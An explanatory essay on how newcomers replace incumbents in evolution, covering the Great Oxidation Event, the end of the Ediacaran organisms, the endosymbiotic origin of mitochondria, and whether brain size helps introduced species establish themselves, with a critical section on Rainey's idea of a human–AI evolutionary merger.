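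Other organisms use up most of this oxygen when they break down dead cells. A surplus remains only if some of the dead matter gets buried first. On the early Earth, dissolved iron and volcanic gases reacted with this surplus. Suppose they could absorb 100 units of oxygen a year. If cyanobacteria produced a surplus of 60 or even 99 units, the air would hold almost no oxygen, but at 101 units it would start to accumulate. Alcott and Poulton describe the event as such a tipping point, and note that patches of oxygenated sea had existed for several hundred million years before it.

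The length of the delay depends on when cyanobacteria began making oxygen, which Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, place between 3.5 and about 2.5 billion years ago. In their model, an earlier start makes the delay longer. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* attributes this to phosphorus, the nutrient that ultimately limits photosynthesis. Patches of oxygenated sea efficiently lost phosphorus to the sediment, so early oxygen producers reduced the supply that later ones needed.

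Kopp, Kirschvink and colleagues (2005), in *The Paleoproterozoic snowball Earth*, doubt that there was a long delay between the origin of cyanobacteria and the rise of oxygen. In their model, oxygen escapes from the sea once the water receives more than about one atom of phosphorus for every 50 of iron. They think the real ratio may have been closer to one for every two. If so, cyanobacteria would have begun to oxidise the air soon after they evolved, so they probably evolved shortly before oxygen rose. The main chemical evidence for a much earlier origin came from molecules in rocks 2.78 billion years old. Kopp and colleagues suggested that these molecules might be contamination, and later work confirmed this.

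### How sulphur dates the change

Sulphur has several stable isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Most natural processes sort them by mass. If a process enriches a mineral in sulphur-34 by 10 parts per thousand, it should enrich it in sulphur-33 by about 5.15. Geologists write the departure from this rule, approximately, as

Δ³³S = δ³³S − 0.515 × δ³⁴S,

where each δ is the enrichment relative to a standard. A mineral with 8 parts per thousand of extra sulphur-33, instead of 5.15, would have a Δ³³S of 2.85.

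When ultraviolet light splits sulphur dioxide in the air, it produces anomalies that break the rule. Plentiful oxygen keeps that light out of the lower air and converts the different sulphur compounds into one, which mixes the anomalies away. Rocks can preserve large anomalies only if oxygen is below about a hundred-thousandth of its present level. The anomalies disappear from the record between about 2.43 and 2.33 billion years ago.

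This is the best evidence for the date, though it has been questioned. Kopp and colleagues pointed out that the anomalies first shrank during a period of glaciations. Glaciers could have ground up rock and washed ordinary sulphur into the sea, which would have diluted the signal even if the air held little oxygen.

### How oxygen poisons a cell

Inside a cell, oxygen molecules pick up stray electrons and turn into superoxide and hydrogen peroxide, which damage DNA and proteins. The small clusters of iron and sulphur that many enzymes need to work are especially vulnerable. Organisms that live in air make enzymes that destroy superoxide and peroxide before these chemicals do much harm.

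Biochemists can partly reconstruct how vulnerable early life was to oxygen by inferring the sequences of ancient proteins from their modern descendants and making those proteins in the laboratory. *Adaptation of Fe-S Cluster Assembly to Rising O2 Levels over Geological Time* did this for two proteins that help build iron-sulphur clusters. The oldest versions, and those dated to around the Great Oxidation Event, worked poorly when oxygen was plentiful, while the modern versions tolerated it well.

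Oxygen also changed which metals cells could get. According to *On the Origin of Superoxide Dismutase*, iron, nickel and manganese dissolved readily in the early oceans while copper and zinc did not, and oxygen reversed this. An organism that survived oxygen's toxicity could still lack the iron its enzymes needed, because the iron had rusted.

But early life may already have had some defences against oxygen. *Innovation and tinkering in the evolution of oxidases* notes that some enzymes that neutralise oxygen's by-products seem to go back to the last common ancestor of all living things. Small amounts of oxygen may have formed inside cells long before there was any in the air.

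### Was there a mass extinction?

In Discover Magazine's *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life*, the biogeochemist Simon Poulton says the rise of oxygen could be called the biggest poisoning in Earth's history. The article calls the resulting extinction one of the planet's most disastrous but cites no evidence for it. Its summary also describes the victims as "anaerobic animals", although animals evolved more than a billion years later.

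West also describes oxygen rising to about its present pressure or higher. Most estimates are far lower. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* puts the initial rise at roughly 1% of the atmosphere, about a twentieth of today's level. *Three enzymes governed the rise of O2 on Earth* (Mrnjavac, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2024) describes two billion years in which oxygen stayed near 1% of its modern level. Even that little oxygen could harm the most sensitive microbes, but it would have left far more of the planet free of oxygen than today.

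Oxygen is toxic and spread widely, so there is good reason to expect that it caused extinctions, but nobody can count them because the fossils are too poor. According to Kopp and colleagues, most supposed microbial fossils from before about two billion years ago are simple shapes, such as filaments, that many unrelated microbes share. Family trees built from DNA include only lineages with living descendants, so even if nine in ten lineages had died out, the survivors' genes could still form a tree with no obvious gap.

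### The collapse in productivity

The best evidence of a biological disaster comes from the end of the Great Oxidation, hundreds of millions of years after oxygen first rose. *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation* (Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues, 2019) uses barite, a sulphate mineral, from the Belcher Islands in northern Canada to estimate how much photosynthesis occurred about 2.02 billion years ago.

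The method depends on a rare isotope, oxygen-17. Reactions high in the atmosphere leave oxygen gas slightly short of it. Photosynthesis adds oxygen without this shortage, so less photosynthesis means a larger shortage in the air. When air weathers sulphur-bearing rock, the sulphate that forms takes about 8 to 15% of its oxygen from the air, and so preserves a trace of the shortage. Sulphates formed during the event have an average shortage of 0.18 parts per thousand, compared with 0.55 to 0.78 in the barites.

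The shortage also depends on how much oxygen and carbon dioxide the air contains, so the team ran its model under several assumptions:

| Oxygen during the event (share of modern) | Oxygen afterwards (share of modern) | Estimated fall in photosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 10–100% | 0.1–1% | Nearly 200-fold |
| 1–10% | 0.1–1% | About 10-fold, from 60% to 6% of modern |
| No change | No change | More than 5-fold |

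Even the smallest estimate is a fall of more than 80%, which Hodgskiss and colleagues think is larger than the fall in any later mass extinction. News reports recast the fall as an extinction. ScienceAlert described a die-off of microorganisms worse than the one that killed the dinosaurs. Its article was about newer work on Russian rocks that casts doubt on whether oxygen had overshot at all.

The result is poor evidence for mass poisoning. Oxygen was probably falling when photosynthesis fell, and Hodgskiss and colleagues attribute the drop in photosynthesis to a shortage of nutrients, most likely phosphorus. The isotopes also track oxygen-producing photosynthesis, so the organisms whose output fell were the cyanobacteria, which were the newcomers. Output could also have fallen without any extinctions if every species survived in smaller numbers.

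Evidence from earlier in the event suggests the opposite. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* infers that phosphorus, productivity and oxygen rose and fell together. Luo, Junium and colleagues (2018), in *Nitrogen fixation sustained productivity*, argue that microbes able to use nitrogen from the air kept productivity up after oxygen appeared. Neither study can rule out heavy losses among anaerobes, since cyanobacteria could have made up for the lost productivity.

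### Did oxygen freeze the planet?

By cooling the planet, oxygen could also have killed organisms it never touched. The young Sun was much dimmer than it is today, and Kopp and colleagues propose that methane, a strong greenhouse gas, kept the Earth warm. Microbes called methanogens made this methane in oxygen-free water. When cyanobacteria spread, their oxygen turned the methane in the air into carbon dioxide, which traps less heat, and pushed the methanogens out of the surface ocean. The planet then froze, perhaps as far as the equator.

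A slowdown in rock weathering might have prevented the freeze. In a colder climate, rocks weather more slowly and remove less carbon dioxide from the air, so volcanic carbon dioxide builds up and warms the planet. But this response takes around a million years, and in the team's model oxygen could destroy the methane in a few million years or less. Replacing the lost warmth could have taken longer still. The team estimates that once the Earth froze, it needed at least 35 million years to escape the ice.

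The physical evidence is a set of glacial deposits in South Africa, mixed with lavas that formed about 11 degrees from the equator. Ice at sea level in the tropics suggests that ice covered nearly the whole planet. Kopp and colleagues thought this glaciation came after three others recorded in Canada, which they did not consider global. In 2017 Ashley Gumsley and colleagues dated the lavas to about 2.43 billion years ago, some 200 million years earlier than Kopp's team had supposed. The new date undermines the proposed sequence, but not the idea that oxygen destroyed a methane greenhouse.

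The order of events is still disputed. *The hard steps model* says that recent work places the first oxidation before the glaciations, as the idea requires. Harada, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans*, consider the relationship unclear. In their model, recovery from a glaciation leads to a great rise in oxygen over the next one to ten million years. A little oxygen could have started a freeze, and the thaw could then have led to much more. In either case, the claim that the ice nearly ended life is inferred from the climate, because the number of deaths can't be measured here either.

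### Were some organisms ready?

Some incumbents had time to adapt if microbes were using oxygen well before it built up in the air. In 2021 Jagoda Jabłońska and Dan Tawfik traced the family trees of enzymes that use or produce oxygen. About 60% of the enzyme families they could date appeared at one point in the tree, roughly 3.1 billion years ago. They concluded that oxygen was widely available to living things long before it built up in the air.

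*A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation* (Davín et al., 2025) infers that most major groups of bacteria began as anaerobes and started using oxygen only after the Great Oxidation Event. The ancestor of cyanobacteria was probably an exception, so these newcomers may have been able to live with oxygen before they started producing it. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it*, lineages that used oxygen diversified faster than anaerobes after the event.

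Bacteria leave few fossils, so Davín and colleagues used the event itself to date their tree. Their finding that most groups began using oxygen afterwards is therefore partly an assumption of the method. The early exception is more informative because it goes against that assumption.

Trost, Gennis and colleagues disagree about the exception in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* (2025). They examined the enzymes that consume oxygen in respiration and concluded that all the main types arose after the event began. The question is hard to settle partly because bacteria often pass genes to distant relatives, so a gene can be much younger than the lineage that now carries it.

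### Where the anaerobes went

Anaerobes are still extremely common. Oxygen enters undisturbed mud slowly, and microbes near the surface use it up, so under much of the seafloor it is gone within a few centimetres. In 2012 Jens Kallmeyer and colleagues estimated that sediments below the seafloor contain about 3 × 10²⁹ microbial cells, roughly as many as all the seawater above. Most of those sediments contain no oxygen. Methanogens live in swamps, deep sediments and the stomachs of cattle. The human gut holds tens of trillions of bacteria, nearly all of which can live without oxygen.

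Most of the deep ocean stayed free of oxygen for well over a billion years after the Great Oxidation Event, because the air still contained so little of it. This gave anaerobes a refuge where they could go on living without changing their chemistry. Animal guts became another refuge only much later, long after the anaerobes had lost the surface.

The survival of some incumbents doesn't show that nothing was lost. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* found far more diverse microbes in the oxygen-free sediment of a sulphur-rich spring than in the water above, which is exposed to air. The study suggests that oxygen has confined many old lineages to places like this. But sediment differs from open water in other ways, such as having many tiny separate spaces, so oxygen may not explain the whole difference.

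Other anaerobes evolved tolerance to oxygen, and some of their descendants came to depend on it, including the bacteria that became mitochondria. Oxygen also gave some anaerobes a new way to get energy. *Oxygenation of Earth’s atmosphere induced metabolic and ecologic transformations* notes that anammox, which gets energy from ammonium and works only without oxygen, appears to have evolved only after oxygenation. Anammox needs nitrite, which was probably scarce before there was oxygen to help make it.

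The anaerobes survived in the mud but disappeared from the sunlit surface, and an unknown number of their lineages went extinct.

### The end of the Ediacaran organisms

Burrowing animals may be a second case. From about 575 to 539 million years ago, soft-bodied organisms shaped like fronds, discs and quilts lived on the seafloor, where microbial mats covered much of the sediment. Some anchored themselves in the mats, and others, such as *Dickinsonia*, probably fed on them. Towards the end of this time, burrowing animals became more common. Burrows break up mats and let oxygenated water into the mud, so the burrowers could have ruined the older organisms' habitat without eating or touching them.

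In 2013 Marc Laflamme, Simon Darroch and colleagues compared three explanations for why the Ediacaran organisms vanish from the fossil record. An environmental catastrophe may have killed them, newer animals may have replaced them, or they may have lived on without leaving fossils. The third is plausible because the mats helped to preserve the bodies, so if burrowers destroyed the mats, the organisms would stop leaving fossils even if they survived. In 2015 Darroch and colleagues reported that one of the last Ediacaran communities, in Namibia, had unusually few species and that poor preservation didn't explain this. They thought this fitted gradual replacement by newer animals.

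The strongest evidence against burrowing animals as the cause comes from an earlier loss. In 2022 Scott Evans and colleagues found that about 80% of the genera known from 560 to 550 million years ago were missing from the next ten million years. If newer animals had caused this, the survivors should have lived differently from the genera that disappeared, but the team found few such differences. The survivors did tend to have a large surface area for their volume, which helps an organism absorb oxygen. This suggests that oxygen in the sea fell.

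Burrowing was also still shallow. Studies of later rocks show that animals did not thoroughly mix the seafloor until long after the Ediacaran organisms had gone. Burrowers may have killed off a few survivors, especially where mats were patchy, but they probably did not cause the main loss. Newer animals may also have helped eliminate those survivors by eating them or taking their food.

### How this differs from competition

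Competition requires some niche overlap, but oxygen from cyanobacteria could harm a methanogen whose niche didn't overlap with theirs at all. Being good at making methane didn't help the methanogen survive. It had to tolerate oxygen or live somewhere oxygen didn't reach, and neither ability had been much use before.

The cyanobacteria had no aims and did not have to be better at anything the methanogens did, but they needed some advantage to become numerous enough to change the air. They took electrons from water, which was available almost everywhere, so they could grow where other photosynthesisers ran out of electrons. Caltech's *Red Earth, White Earth, Green Earth, Black Earth*, a popular account of Kirschvink and Kopp's work, says cyanobacteria overtook their less efficient predecessors. Those predecessors may have suffered from ordinary competition for light and nutrients as well as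 from oxygen.

Harm of this kind does not slow as the incumbents decline. A predator starves as its prey runs out, but cyanobacteria lost nothing when an anaerobe died, because their output depended on light, water and phosphorus. Damage to the cyanobacteria themselves could slow that output. If Kopp and colleagues are right about the ice, waste oxygen from the cyanobacteria caused the seas they lived in to freeze.

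## What became of the partners in the merger that produced mitochondria?

A newcomer can also end up as part of an incumbent. About two billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside another microbe. Its descendants are the mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of the usable energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. Both partners' lineages survive in nearly all of these cells, but mitochondria have lost almost all their genes and can't live on their own.

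### Evidence for the merger

Several features of mitochondria suggest that they began as organisms living inside another organism, a relationship called *endosymbiosis*. Mitochondria have their own DNA and their own ribosomes, which build proteins, and new mitochondria form only when old ones divide. Some antibiotics that block bacterial ribosomes also block those in mitochondria.

The best evidence that mitochondria descend from bacteria comes from the RNA in ribosomes, which all cells have. *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* explains that the ribosomal RNA encoded in mitochondrial DNA resembles that of bacteria. If mitochondria had developed from the cell's own parts, it should resemble the ribosomal RNA encoded in the cell's nucleus. Plant mitochondria, whose sequences change slowly, pointed to the alphaproteobacteria as the specific group.

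The host was related to the archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but have different membranes and machinery for reading genes. Its closest known relatives are the Asgard archaea, which biologists discovered about ten years ago. They have hundreds of genes that biologists had previously found only in eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, according to the review *Asgard archaea*.

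### How did it begin?

In 1998 William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed the *hydrogen hypothesis*, in which the host was an archaeon that lived on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, and the bacterium released both as waste when it had no oxygen. Archaea in closer contact with the bacteria got more hydrogen, so natural selection favoured archaea that wrapped around the bacteria. But a surrounded bacterium would starve unless food reached it through the host. Martin and Müller suggested that the host acquired bacterial genes for taking in sugars and breaking them down, and then no longer needed hydrogen. Some eukaryotes that live without oxygen have relatives of mitochondria that make hydrogen, which fits the hypothesis, though this ability could have arisen later.

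In an older account, the host ate bacteria and failed to digest one. To engulf prey, a cell needs a flexible membrane and an internal skeleton to move it, and biologists have not confirmed that any archaeon can engulf prey.

The bacterium may instead have been a parasite. Rickettsias, the alphaproteobacteria that cause typhus, live inside cells and take energy from them, and early family trees placed mitochondria close to rickettsias. But in 2018 Joran Martijn and colleagues placed the mitochondrial lineage outside all the alphaproteobacteria they sampled, which weakened the case for a parasitic ancestor.

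The bacterium could therefore have started as a supplier, as prey or as a parasite, and any of these could have led to the same dependence.

### What the Asgard archaea have added

Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, traced the origins of widespread eukaryotic genes. They used 30 million protein sequences from 993 eukaryote species and 75 million from bacteria and archaea, leaving out rarer genes that particular species might have picked up later. For each protein family, they estimated how likely each group of microbes was to be the closest relative. Among the 4,290 sets of proteins with the clearest results, Asgard archaea received half of the total weight in these estimates. Alphaproteobacteria made a small contribution, mostly related to energy and the assembly of iron-sulphur clusters.

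The team infers that the host had already evolved many eukaryotic features before it captured the bacterium. The family trees alone can't show this, because a gene inherited from Asgard archaea might have taken on its present role only after the merger. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* tests the order more directly. Many of the duplicated genes behind eukaryotic features arose in the host's lineage before the ancestor of mitochondria split from its closest sampled relatives. The merger must have come after that split, and therefore after these duplications. However, dates this old are uncertain, and the Asgard archaea that biologists have grown so far are about as small and simple as other archaea.

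Membranes are a problem for any account with an archaeal host, because eukaryotes build theirs from bacterial kinds of fat. Either the host replaced its membrane fats, or a bacterium first engulfed the archaeon and the mitochondrial ancestor arrived in a second merger. Tobiasson and colleagues consider replacement the simpler explanation. Gradual replacement is at least feasible, since in 2018 Antonella Caforio and colleagues engineered bacteria that grew with up to 30% archaeal fats in their membranes.

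### How the bacterium lost its independence

A bacterium living inside a cell gets many nutrients ready-made. Mutations that break its genes for making those nutrients do little harm, so the genes gradually disappear.

Other genes moved to the nucleus. When a bacterium died inside the host, some of its DNA could become part of the host's. In 1990 Peter Thorsness and Thomas Fox measured this movement in yeast. DNA they had placed in mitochondria reached the nucleus in about one cell in 50,000 per generation, and movement in the other direction was at least 100,000 times rarer. A likely reason is that a cell can survive when one of its many mitochondria breaks open, but not when its only nucleus does.

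A gene that has moved to the nucleus is useful to the mitochondrion only if its protein can get back into the mitochondrion. Many such proteins carry a tag that channels in the mitochondrial membranes recognise. Once the copy in the nucleus works, the bacterium can lose the original. Mitochondria now contain more than 1,000 different proteins, and their own DNA encodes about 1% of them, according to *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition*.

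The host also gained access to the bacterium's energy. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which a free-living bacterium gains nothing by exporting. Mitochondria have a carrier that sends ATP out and brings the spent form back in. The gene for this carrier is in the nucleus and has no known bacterial counterpart, so the host probably supplied it.

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost the ability to reproduce on its own. In humans, genes in the nucleus encode the enzymes that copy mitochondrial DNA and the proteins that divide mitochondria.

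The table compares two mitochondria with three living alphaproteobacteria.

| Organism or organelle | Length of DNA (letters) | Genes for proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Human mitochondrion | 16,569 | 13 |
| Mitochondrion of *Reclinomonas americana*, a single-celled eukaryote | About 69,000 | 67 |
| *Rickettsia prowazekii*, which lives inside cells | 1.1 million | 834 |
| *Pelagibacter ubique*, free-living | 1.3 million | 1,354 |
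| *Caulobacter crescentus*, free-living | 4.0 million | 3,767 |

Human mitochondria have 13 genes for proteins and 24 for RNA that helps build those proteins. *Pelagibacter* has unusually few genes for a free-living organism, but it has about 100 times as many protein genes as a human mitochondrion.

### Which partner did better?

The host was the incumbent, since the bacterium entered its cell. The bacterium was probably better at getting energy from food, at least where there was oxygen, but it did not replace the host. Which of them did better depends on the measure of success.

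The two partners did about equally well if we judge by descendants, because nearly every eukaryotic cell contains both lineages. Mitochondria are ahead if we count copies. A human liver cell usually has one or two nuclei and can have more than a thousand mitochondria.

The host did far better than the bacterium, judged by the genes that survive. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* links about 50% of eukaryotic genes to Asgard archaea. Of the genes related to bacteria, it links only 4 to 7% specifically to alphaproteobacteria. Even if all the remaining genes were bacterial, the alphaproteobacterial ones would make up at most 3.5% of the total, so the host's share would be at least 14 times as large. This comparison probably understates the bacterium's contribution, because bacteria often swap genes and the mitochondrial ancestor may have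 carried some that now look as if they came from other groups.

Both partners lost some control over their own reproduction, though the bacterium lost more. The nucleus has most of the genes that control when mitochondria multiply, but nearly all eukaryotes need mitochondria to survive.

The relatives of both partners also survived without merging. Asgard archaea still live in sediments, and *Pelagibacter* and its close relatives are among the most numerous organisms in the sea. But in 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that eukaryotes hold about 85% of the carbon in living things, most of it in plants.

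But failed mergers would have left no composite descendants to study, so the success of eukaryotes can't show how often such partnerships succeed.

### Conflicts that remain

Mitochondria can still evolve in ways that harm the rest of the organism. Most plants inherit them only through the seed parent, so mitochondrial genes in pollen are usually not passed on. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if it increases the number of seeds even slightly.

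Suppose a plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A mitochondrial gene then makes the plant male-sterile, and the energy saved on pollen lets it produce 110 seeds. All 110 inherit its mitochondria, compared with 100 before. But each seed has a one-in-two chance of inheriting a particular copy of a nuclear gene, so the expected number of copies passed on falls from 100 to 55. Natural selection therefore favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production, and botanists have found such genes in many species.

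Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent prevents a different conflict. Rainey (2023) notes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that if offspring received mitochondria from both parents, harmful mitochondrial mutations could spread and damage the offspring.

### Hosts that dropped their partner

At least one group of eukaryotes has completely lost its mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, where there is little oxygen. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* describes how researchers searched its genes for mitochondrial proteins and found none. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirms the loss in two related species and dates it to about 100 million years ago.

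These organisms still needed iron-sulphur clusters, which mitochondria help to make in other eukaryotes. They had acquired genes from other bacteria for making the clusters in a different way. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers that they did so before losing the mitochondrion, because a close relative has both the new genes and a reduced mitochondrion. Once the host could make the clusters without its mitochondrion, it could lose it.

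Some insects have replaced their partners too. In 2018 Yu Matsuura and colleagues reported that many Japanese cicadas had lost a bacterium that makes nutrients for other cicadas and now house a fungus instead. The fungus is closely related to species that kill cicadas.

### A more recent merger

Mitochondria are so old that the early stages of their evolution are hard to reconstruct, but a marine alga called *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* may show what an intermediate stage looks like. It contains a bacterium called UCYN-A, which turns nitrogen from the air into a form the alga can use and receives carbon compounds in return. *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* (2024) argues that the bacterium has become part of the cell and calls it a "nitroplast".

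Two results support this claim. The bacterium divides in step with the alga's other compartments, and it imports proteins encoded by the alga's genes. The Scientist's *The First Nitrogen-Fixing Organelle Found in Marine Alga* reports that the imported proteins include some for making amino acids and fixing nitrogen.

UCYN-A and its partner have evolved together for about 91 million years, according to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*. UCYN-A is a cyanobacterium, but it has lost the genes for the kind of photosynthesis that put oxygen in the air. Its genome is about 1.4 million letters long, which is small for a cyanobacterium but still roughly 85 times as long as a human mitochondrion's.

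The partners do not depend on each other equally. The alga can lose the bacterium in culture when it gets nitrogen from another source, but nobody had grown the bacterium by 2021, according to *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont*. The evidence that UCYN-A is an organelle comes from only one of up to eight sublineages, according to *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A*, and the others may be less integrated.

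### Could humans and AI merge?

Rainey argues that people and their AI devices could become a single unit of natural selection, as the archaeon and the bacterium did. For this to happen, he says, pairs of people and devices must differ from one another, the differences must affect how many children people have, and the children must inherit the combination. People already reproduce, so only the devices would need to be copied. A law could require everyone to have an AI device and to pass its contents on to their children's devices. Selection would then favour pairs that worked well together, and Rainey expects people to become so dependent on their devices that the law would eventually be unnecessary.

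He supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one red and one green, which grew together in 60 small wells. The green strain grew faster. Every 48 hours, the experimenters chose 30 of the communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mix, both strains persisted.

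The experiment shows that selection on partnerships can keep a faster-growing partner from taking over, but the experimenters did the selecting throughout. Rainey predicts, based on models rather than this result, that the strains would eventually evolve ways to keep the mix stable without help.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, warns that the lineage that starts a merger may not end up in charge. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, while the bacterium became a subordinate supplier of energy. Humans could find themselves in the bacterium's position, even though they made the AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a similar possibility from Rainey's work with Michael Hochberg, in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Hochberg says such a change need not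 be threatening, because in many earlier mergers the parts lost their autonomy but formed more stable organisms. That is little comfort if humans are one of the parts, because people, unlike mitochondria, have plans of their own to give up.

### Objections to the proposal

Rainey's paper appeared in a collection on whether human societies are becoming evolutionary individuals. The collection's editors, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), call the field "still largely speculative" in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*. In the same collection, McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, doubts that such a change has gone very far. Nejad Kourki (2025) agrees in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, arguing that natural selection builds complex adaptations in things that reproduce, while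 societies mostly grow or persist.

This objection doesn't directly refute Rainey, who also thinks societies are unlikely to become individuals. His pairs include people, who do have children. Nejad Kourki describes a related and more damaging argument by Kim Sterelny, that people learn from many others in their community, so cultural traits rarely follow a clear line from parent to child. The same is true of AI. If a company gives millions of families the same system and updates every copy at once, children will inherit little from their parents' devices that their neighbours don't also have. Rainey's law would have to prevent this, and he does not explain why a society would adopt it.

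Human generations are also slow, at about 27 years each, while companies replace their AI systems every year or so. Selection could hardly refine a partnership between humans and AI if the AI changed many times before the children grew up. Rainey's 2026 article suggests that selection could act faster on businesses. If an AI system stored a firm's routines and knowledge, people could copy it to start new firms that resembled the old one, and competition would favour the firms that spread best. This process would not depend on human reproduction, but firms would still need to copy their routines faithfully enough for differences between them to last.

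Rainey argues that AI differs from tools like a hammer because it can learn from its user and respond immediately, so dependence could develop quickly. But dependence alone is not enough to create a new evolutionary individual, since people can come to rely on a machine within a few years without passing that particular partnership on to their children.

Even if a merger produced a true evolutionary individual, the partners would not necessarily think as a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes five levels of integration between humans and AI, from using a tool to sharing memories and representations that both can revise. It describes help with organising or retrieving information as common today and the highest level as "Not established".

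It is also unclear who would control the merged individual. In the merger that produced mitochondria, and so far in the alga, the host kept most control. In Rainey's original proposal, humans look like the host because they reproduce and pass the AI on. But one reason genes moved from mitochondria to the nucleus is that a cell can survive losing one of its many mitochondria. A central AI system with a billion users could also survive losing any one of them.

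## Has intelligence ever decided a replacement?

Apart from the rise of humans, nobody has found a well-supported case in which a newcomer replaced an incumbent because it was more intelligent. Animals with relatively large brains seem to settle in new places more easily, at least among birds and land mammals. But cheilostome bryozoans, the brown tree snake and cyanobacteria all prevailed over incumbents even though they had little or no intelligence themselves.

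### Fitness and general intelligence

Biological *fitness* is how well a type of organism survives and reproduces in a particular environment. An organism's fitness can therefore change with its environment even if the organism stays the same. For example, the kākāpō's habit of freezing when alarmed was useful until cats arrived.

*General intelligence* is the ability to solve new problems in many environments within a lifetime. *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, a study of lizards, defines animal intelligence similarly, as the ability to solve new challenges quickly, solve the same challenge in more than one way, and handle several kinds of challenge.

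Intelligence can increase fitness, but large brains also have disadvantages. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult human's body mass but uses nearly 20% of the body's energy, according to figures cited in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016). The paper also cites an experiment in which biologists bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. The large-brained fish had 19% fewer offspring.

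Whether the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks depends on how much conditions vary. For example, two kinds of bird might live on an island that has wet years and dry years. The specialist has a beak suited to the seeds of wet years, so its numbers double in a wet year and fall by 60% in a dry one. The cleverer bird can find other food in dry years but raises fewer chicks, so its numbers grow by 20% every year. After ten wet years in a row, there are about 1,000 times as many specialists as before, but only about six times as many clever birds. If wet and dry years alternate, the number of specialists falls by 20% every two years, while the number of clever birds grows by 44%.

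Lineages can also adapt without any individual working anything out. The brown tree snake inherited its habit of hunting at night from ancestors that hunted well enough to breed.

### Do larger brains help newcomers settle?

Researchers can't give the same intelligence test to hundreds of species, so they usually use brain size as a stand-in. Absolute size is misleading because large animals need large brains to run large bodies; a cow's brain, for example, weighs several times as much as a macaque's. Across mammals, brain mass rises roughly as the two-thirds power of body mass, so a mammal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain about four times as heavy. *Relative brain size* is how far a species' brain is above or below the size expected for its body.

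People have released animals all over the world, which lets biologists compare the species that settled with those that died out.

| Animals | Introductions | Species | Did species with relatively large brains settle more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 645 | 195 | Yes |
| Mammals | 446 | 66 | Yes |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 561 | 72 | Yes, except in Australasia |
| Fish | 133 | 17 | No effect found |

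Daniel Sol and colleagues, who published the bird result in 2005, also found that large-brained birds more often invent new ways of feeding, and that this helped to explain their success. This is the best evidence that thinking itself matters, rather than some other benefit of a large brain.

Three years later, Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, reported a similar pattern in mammals. Of the 446 introductions they studied, 343 (77%) succeeded, meaning they produced a lasting population. The team left out introductions from the previous 20 years because it might be too early to tell whether they had succeeded. Species with large brains for their size were more likely to succeed, even after the team allowed for the number of animals released, the range of habitats each species uses, how fast it breeds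 and several other factors. Absolute brain size made no detectable difference. The number of animals released was a stronger predictor than relative brain size.

The evidence from cold-blooded animals is weaker. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found that amphibians and reptiles with relatively large brains settled more often in six of the world's seven major regions. In three of those six, the data were also consistent with no effect, and two of those three had only one or two recorded failures to compare with the successes. In the seventh region, Australasia, species with relatively small brains settled more often. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food is scarce there and large brains use too much energy, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

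They also doubt that intelligence necessarily explains the pattern. Amphibians and reptiles lack some of the forebrain structures that researchers associate with flexible behaviour in birds and mammals. A larger brain could instead give them sharper senses or better control of movement. A lizard that sees an unfamiliar predator sooner may survive without being better at solving problems.

The ecologist John Drake looked for the same pattern in fish after reading about the birds, according to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*. He found no link between brain size and success in the 133 introductions or in a less detailed analysis of 39 species. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that parental care mattered more, with fish that guard their eggs or give birth to live young settling more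 often than fish that leave their eggs unguarded. With so few species, Drake could have missed a modest effect of brain size, but his result makes it harder to claim that brain size matters across all vertebrates.

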